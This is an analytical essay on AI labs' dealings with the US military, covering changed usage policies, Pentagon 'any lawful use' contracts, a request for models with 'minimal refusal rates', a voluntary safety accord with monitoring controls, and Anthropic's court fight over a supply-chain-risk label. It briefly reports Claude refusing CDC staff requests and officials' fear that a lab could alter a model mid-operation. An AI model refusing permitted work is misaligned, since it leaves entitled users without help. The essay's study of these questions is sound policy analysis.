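If the army bought a model that obeyed every order from the president, engineers in California could no longer overrule an elected leader, which would settle Sankar's complaint. But if the model also replaced analysts, clerks and junior officers, those people would no longer be there to refuse an illegal order, and a president could seize power more easily.

A model trained to refuse illegal orders restores some of that protection. But if a lab decides what the model will refuse, a private company again has a veto over the state. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the most important refusals into the law on military purchasing. A president who disagreed with them would then have to persuade legislators instead of threatening a supplier. This approach fits constitutional patriotism well, but Congress is slow and laws are vague, so somebody would still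 have to interpret the statute when training the model.

A single national lab would end the state's dependence on private suppliers, but it would give a would-be dictator only one organisation to capture. Several competing labs would be harder to capture, and any one lab's refusal to cooperate would matter less. They might also make accidents more likely, since more teams usually raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

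| Remedy | Defiance | Dependence | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership with voting control | Strong: the state can overrule or replace the managers | Weak: the same few organisations still supply it | Harmful: a president gains direct command of a lab |
| Utility-style regulation | Moderate: a lab must serve the state on the same terms as others | Strong: it keeps more suppliers in business | Moderate: it helps only if the regulator is independent of the president |
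| Contract limits set by the lab | Harmful: they give the firm a veto | Weak: they create no new supplier | Moderate: they help while the lab is honest and can afford to say no |
| Outside audit | Weak: an auditor can expose a refusal but not reverse it | Moderate: buyers learn what they are really getting | Moderate: auditors may find a secret loyalty or a version without safeguards |

Utility-style regulation and outside audits are the two remedies that make none of the worries worse, but an audit depends on someone else acting on its findings. Auditors may also hesitate to accuse a chief executive whose lab pays them or a president who can dismiss them. They would be harder for either to silence if they also reported to Congress and the law protected their jobs.

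## How government partnerships change what labs do

A government can change how a lab behaves without owning it or passing a law. It can set conditions when it buys the lab's models, give some of its staff security clearances, speed up its building permits, decide which countries may import its chips, and commission its executives as military officers. Labs also influence the government, partly because officials learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that sell it.

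### Project Maven and the pledges that followed

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. When the rest of the company found out in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. According to Fortune (2026), several resigned before management gave in.

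According to AP, Google published its AI principles days after confirming that it would not renew the contract. Google promised not to build weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped both prohibitions. Two executives wrote in *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the new principles, that the company would respect international law and human rights and check that each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. In 2018 Google had applied the same risk-benefit test to projects with a general risk of harm, but had ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Since the 2025 change, it has been free to judge weapons projects by that test too.

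OpenAI removed the explicit ban on military use from its usage policy without an announcement. Until 10 January 2024 the policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version kept weapons as an example of forbidden harm but no longer mentioned the military. An army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process purchase orders, which the old wording seemed to forbid.

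Meta kept the wording of its terms but made exceptions. It opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024 and later to some American allies. Whether Meta's terms permit a military use therefore depends on which country's military wants it, so this is the clearest of the three cases of a company favouring its own country.

| Company | Date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
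| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harming people, for example by developing or using weapons |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | No military use of Llama and no espionage | The same ban, with exemptions for the US government and later for allies |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks |

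### Why the policies changed

OpenAI and Meta both acted while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's call for loyalty can't explain what they did. OpenAI has indicated that it changed its policy partly because of the prospect of government work. The company first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer and more readable. Its spokesman then told The Intercept that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the new policy gave it "the ability to have these discussions".

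The money was modest at first. The Pentagon contracts that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI won in mid-2025 were worth at most $200 million each. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together plan to spend $200 million on equipment and buildings about every two and a half hours in 2026. But a first contract can lead to bigger ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

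Google's stated reasons were that democracies should lead the global competition for AI and that companies should help support national security. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. The timing looks suspicious, but Google had been returning to military work for years. In December 2022, it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Its executives may also have changed their minds about defence work, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

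Rivalry between the labs probably matters more than any of this. In April 2026 nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against a new classified contract, and this time management ignored them. In 2018 Google could believe that its refusal would set an example, but by 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms. Refusing would have lost Google the business without depriving the Pentagon of much.

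Despite the pressure, labs could still refuse the Pentagon. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. So Google still had limits, but it no longer published a rule showing outsiders what they were. Anthropic had the same customer and rivals as Google but rejected the Pentagon's terms altogether.

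### Six ways to influence a lab

Contracts let the Pentagon influence models while labs are still developing them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The four 2025 contracts allowed the Pentagon to "inform development / release of technologies" by giving labs test data for military tasks and briefing them on its missions and on threats. The Pentagon hoped this would help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

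Security clearances determine who inside a lab may know how the military uses its model. They normally go only to American citizens, which rules out many lab employees, and those who have one can't discuss classified work with uncleared colleagues. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), the Google employees who protested in April warned that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. The 2018 protest succeeded because employees found out about Maven, and they are much less likely to find out about a classified project.

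The government can also set conditions for every supplier through its purchasing rules. One of Trump's July 2025 orders required models sold to federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, developers would have to adjust the guardrails on those models. A lab can build a separate version for the government, but if that is expensive, the lab may change the model everybody uses.

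Help with power and permits is the most directly connected to scaling. Another order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Department of Energy then picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private companies to build AI data centres on. This help rewards size, but its effect is hard to judge because the companies were already building about as fast as they could find electricity.

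Export controls give the American government a say in where labs expand. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would help build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. The project depends on Nvidia chips, which need American export licences, so OpenAI could not proceed without the government's approval. The government also imposed export controls on Anthropic in 2026 as one of several penalties.

Some people serve in both the technology industry and the military. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time advisers from technology companies, and made its first four members lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. OpenAI won its $200 million contract within days, but the timing is poor evidence of favouritism because negotiations on that scale take months.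 The Army said that the four would not work on anything that could benefit their companies. But an officer who has spent years selling software may still see a military problem as one that software can solve, and that is harder to prevent.

### The demand for any lawful use

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials a strategy for military AI (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials until 8 July to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

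A usage policy is a lab's list of forbidden uses, and it can be stricter than the law. For example, American law has let agencies buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A lab could forbid an agency from analysing such data with its model, unless their contract allows the agency to use the model for any lawful purpose.

The clause would answer Sankar's complaint about labs that limit what an elected government may do, but it works well only if the law is up to date with the technology. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. Defense One (2026) explained that the military's use of AI would now have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

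Some of the Pentagon's other limits are its own policies, which it can change without asking Congress. In the same memorandum, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

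In the memorandum, Hegseth also called for the newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A lab that takes months to prepare a secure version of its model may therefore lose business. But the 30 days start only when the lab releases the model, so the rule does not penalise a lab for training its next model more slowly.

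### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the military's classified networks. It published parts of the text the next day, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added clauses on surveillance on 2 March after heavy criticism. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", with these limits:

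| Subject | What the published text rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Helping people to choose targets and plan strikes |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Taking a decision that the same rules reserve for a person | Advising the person who takes it |
| Surveillance | Deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies | Surveillance of foreigners, and information about Americans that turns up unintentionally |
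| Policing | Law enforcement inside the United States, with some exceptions | Whatever the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws allow |

The Pentagon also confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

The weapons clause bars OpenAI's model from directing autonomous weapons only when the rules require human control. The main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials.

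OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models stay in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Keeping models in the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection, but less of one if a simple program flies the drone and a model in a data centre selects the targets.

Day to day, the Pentagon decides whether a use is lawful, and the published clauses do not name anyone to settle disagreements. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that screen requests, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. The classifiers are probably more useful than the legal wording because they can stop a request before a dispute arises. But a classifier may be unable to distinguish a list of foreign suspects' telephone numbers from a list of American protesters' numbers.

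OpenAI says that later changes in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. But it cites several laws for the surveillance limits without specifying which version applies, and in one place it mentions only "applicable law".

The Intercept (2026) objected in March that nobody could check OpenAI's claims without seeing the whole contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that, as of 3 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the added clauses. By September, OpenAI was saying that its signed agreement reflected all its published limits.

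Anthropic's Amodei called competitor OpenAI's Pentagon deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. OpenAI claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

### What the other companies accepted

Google accepted looser terms in late April, allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that Google does not intend the models for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but The Next Web describes these limits as advisory. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings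 at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Some had agreed only in principle and had no contract yet. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it wanted more suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic. He also described guardrails as "negotiable", which suggests the standard clause was less uniform in practice than Hegseth's memorandum implied. Nvidia, for example, got language about civil liberties and constitutional rights into its agreement, a source told the Los Angeles Times.

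### The request for minimal refusals

Labs train their models to refuse some requests, but refusals that make sense for the public can hinder soldiers. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, will not help rank targets for an air strike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract document, P00003, under which OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

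It is well established that the Pentagon asked for this, since OpenAI itself says that the Pentagon proposed the wording. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to it is disputed:

- A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February to accept the contents of P00003.
- The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not final.
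- OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesman says that the phrase is in no active contract with the company.

OpenAI's account is plausible, because drafts often circulate under the same number as the final text. But the Pentagon had promised to supply the correct document and had not done so when the article appeared on 8 September. The 27 February version has the same heading about mission models, and the government has blacked out everything beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has an interest in the matter, but that does not affect what is in the government's files.

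There is no public evidence that OpenAI delivered a model with minimal refusals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder, because a lab can train a model to refuse less and still screen its requests with a separate classifier. The phrase by itself therefore does not contradict OpenAI's claim that it supplies no models with their "guardrails off".

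The February version clearly allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military commands in the field. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, which may have one.

### How labs influence the government

The four contracts of 2025 also made the labs advisers to the Pentagon. Google agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI and to brief the department on how adversaries use the technology. All four labs promised to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and to forecast the risks their next models might bring.

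AI labs know things about their models that officials cannot easily find out, so it makes sense for officials to ask them. But a lab gains if the Pentagon decides to adopt more AI. Khlaaf told The Intercept that labs' forecasts tend to stress risks that suit the labs, such as an arms race, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

Labs also try to influence policy in public. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, asking for federal rules to override state laws, a right to train on copyrighted material, and help with infrastructure and exports. In July Trump offered the industry something on each of these points. He may already have held these views, and other companies wanted much the same, but the labs did not have to wait for the government to define the national interest.

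The industry's lobbying on defence has grown quickly, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists several of its people who now hold office. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, worked for the weapons maker Anduril. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said that leading AI companies had successfully presented too much regulation as a danger to national security.

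Labs lobby for different policies, however. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. Both sides say they want America to stay ahead in AI.

### The White House accord

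Trump responded to the labs' hacking incidents and the calls for a slower pace with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking into systems.
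2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two audits may not be comparable. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that Biden obtained voluntary promises from similar companies in 2023, and that many developers already have internal safety teams. For them, the outside audit and the board committee are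 probably the most demanding parts.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord does not limit how fast anyone may scale. Setting standards together carries some legal risk because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination on pacing.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In that role Michael wants the labs' newest models quickly, and he will now help judge how dangerous they are.

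CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for a board committee to have reviewed its compliance.

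A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Falsely claiming to have met them would be riskier, since regulators and shareholders can sue a company for misleading them. The accord may therefore work best on companies that publish detailed descriptions of their audits, which it does not require.

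## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. The government then banned Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. Both sides said they were acting for the country's good, so the case is a useful test of who gets to decide what serves the nation.

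The case raises three questions: whether a firm may decline a sale to its own government, whether the government may then buy from someone else, and whether it may punish the firm for declining. A person can answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

### Two years of military work

The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out what neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. A Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National Law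 Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself.

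These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept any lawful use, a term that Hegseth later demanded in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and Lin found the tone consistently respectful.

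Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a Pentagon software supplier that officials took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court file identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality, or something else. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but by then officials had begun to wonder whether they could count on Claude during an operation.

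### The deadline and the Defense Production Act

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act.

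Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It is unclear whether the act could force a software company to drop a contractual limit or retrain a model, and Hegseth never tested this. If he had used the act successfully, Anthropic could no longer have lawfully declined, which would have changed the answer to the first of the three questions.

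Lin was only partly right to think Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. One treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A government can badly need a product and still distrust its supplier, and the need makes an unreliable supplier more worrying. But it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software to the army. The threats are consistent only if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would openly refuse, as it already had.

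On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the change.

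A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service".

Hegseth seems to have meant that a patriotic supplier accepts the government's terms. His complaint was not about where Anthropic sold its models or how fast it built them. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, but its limit on autonomous weapons only repeats existing rules, while Anthropic's went beyond them.

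Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic received its notices the next day. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Agencies with no military role also obeyed Trump's post. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Four days later Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one for each statute.

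### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon also argued against corporate vetoes on practical grounds, saying that commanders must know before an operation starts that their software will do its job.

Some facts supported the Pentagon's position. In 2025 Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The remark about the January operation suggested that Anthropic might read its contract more strictly than the Pentagon did. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An officer with two minutes to stop a swarm of drones would not have time to do that.

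The Pentagon also had a reason to care which AI models its contractors used. A weapons maker might build Claude into a product it sold to the army, and the army could then depend on Claude without buying it from Anthropic.

The government's first explanation of the risk was wrong. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A model does not change after the Pentagon installs it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government stopped defending Michael's claim in court. It argued instead that a future model might contain a harmful change that tests would miss, but it conceded that this is true of any lab's models. The government was left with only its claim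 that it could not trust Anthropic.

The CDC incident was also weaker evidence than it looked. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem after hearing about it.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. It kept Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model could not yet do such work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. The judgment about reliability is technical and temporary, because a later model might be reliable enough. The Pentagon could reply that a helicopter maker also knows how much its helicopter can safely lift, but a commander may still decide to overload it in an emergency.

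Anthropic's reason for refusing mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, a model could combine the personal data agencies already buy lawfully into profiles of millions of people. On this view, a programme can be lawful and still violate the rights the law was supposed to protect.

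This is more of a political judgment, so Sankar's objection that labs have no mandate applies. But it isn't decisive, because Anthropic only declined to supply a tool for surveillance and didn't try to stop the government from conducting surveillance at all. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That weakens Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted to seize "veto power" over military operations, since a company has little leverage over a customer it is helping to leave.

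The offer did not solve the Pentagon's problem, because changing suppliers takes months. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, reportedly using Claude to help plan strikes. For a while the Pentagon depended on a company it had just called a danger, though the Pentagon had chosen when to start the dispute.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The ruling covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national-security systems.

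She found first that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that:

- it had engaged in protected speech,
- the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and
- the speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have created the same risk even if the company had said nothing publicly. They also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements.

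Lin did not believe them. In his memorandum, Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's two limits had applied throughout its work for the Pentagon, and no official had called them a security risk before the dispute became public. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that officials were willing to reach a deal quietly after making an example of Anthropic.

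Her best evidence is how far the penalties reached. Fear of a faulty weapon does not explain why a housing agency had to give up Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it to answer customers' emails. She is less convincing when she interprets the accusation that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military as a complaint about publicity. Trump and Hegseth both used the phrase while attacking Anthropic's terms of service, so they may have been at least as angry about the refusal itself.

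Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by damaging the company's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving its reasons or letting Anthropic respond. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that the feared backdoor did not exist.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also held that the section did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government won on one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers. Lin also said the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

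### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, requires. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

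On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

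Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. According to RedState, he had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, but he thought the statute depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that Hegseth had acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's views on regulating AI. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the statute requires before a designation, but considered the error harmless. They also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

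Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition at all. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All three judges are Republican appointees, so the split was not along party lines.

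There is a good argument for reading "otherwise manipulate" more narrowly than the majority did. The phrase comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, and people normally read the last item in such a list as similar to the others. For example, they wouldn't read a ban on "stabbing, shooting or otherwise harming" guests as covering a bad dinner. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

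The majority's reading also covers a great many products. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and under this reading a truck maker that fits a speed limiter has manipulated how the truck works. The majority's defenders can answer that a designation requires more than this, because Hegseth also had to find that it was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. But Lin found nothing in her case file showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, so that safeguard may be weak if judges accept such findings easily.

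### Why both rulings can stand

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious additions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Who decided the case | Judge Lin | The D.C. Circuit |
| Main motive, as the court saw it | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
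| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, so a company can be a risk under one but not the other. The D.C. Circuit made this point and did not reject Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from Pentagon work.

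The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, but Lin thought he was punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit disagreed.

The judges reached different conclusions partly because they had different risks in mind. Lin looked for a danger of secret sabotage, found no evidence of one, and thought a hearing could have cleared up the mistake. Katsas was concerned with an open refusal. Anthropic admitted that it restricts what Claude will do, so he needed no proof of a hidden plan, and a hearing would probably have changed nothing. His approach makes the designation easier to justify in law but also makes it seem less necessary, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can usually choose another product.

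On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

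The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to defend if the ruling applies to any supplier whose product has limits. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to step in.

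### What the ban cost and what the government kept

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

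The company made this estimate for a lawsuit and assumed that all the penalties would stay in force. Lin blocked most of them on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's post. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's rising revenue in April and June as proof that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight, reasonably enough, because the growth came after she stepped in. The actual losses are probably much smaller than the company feared, and it still sold shares to the public in November.

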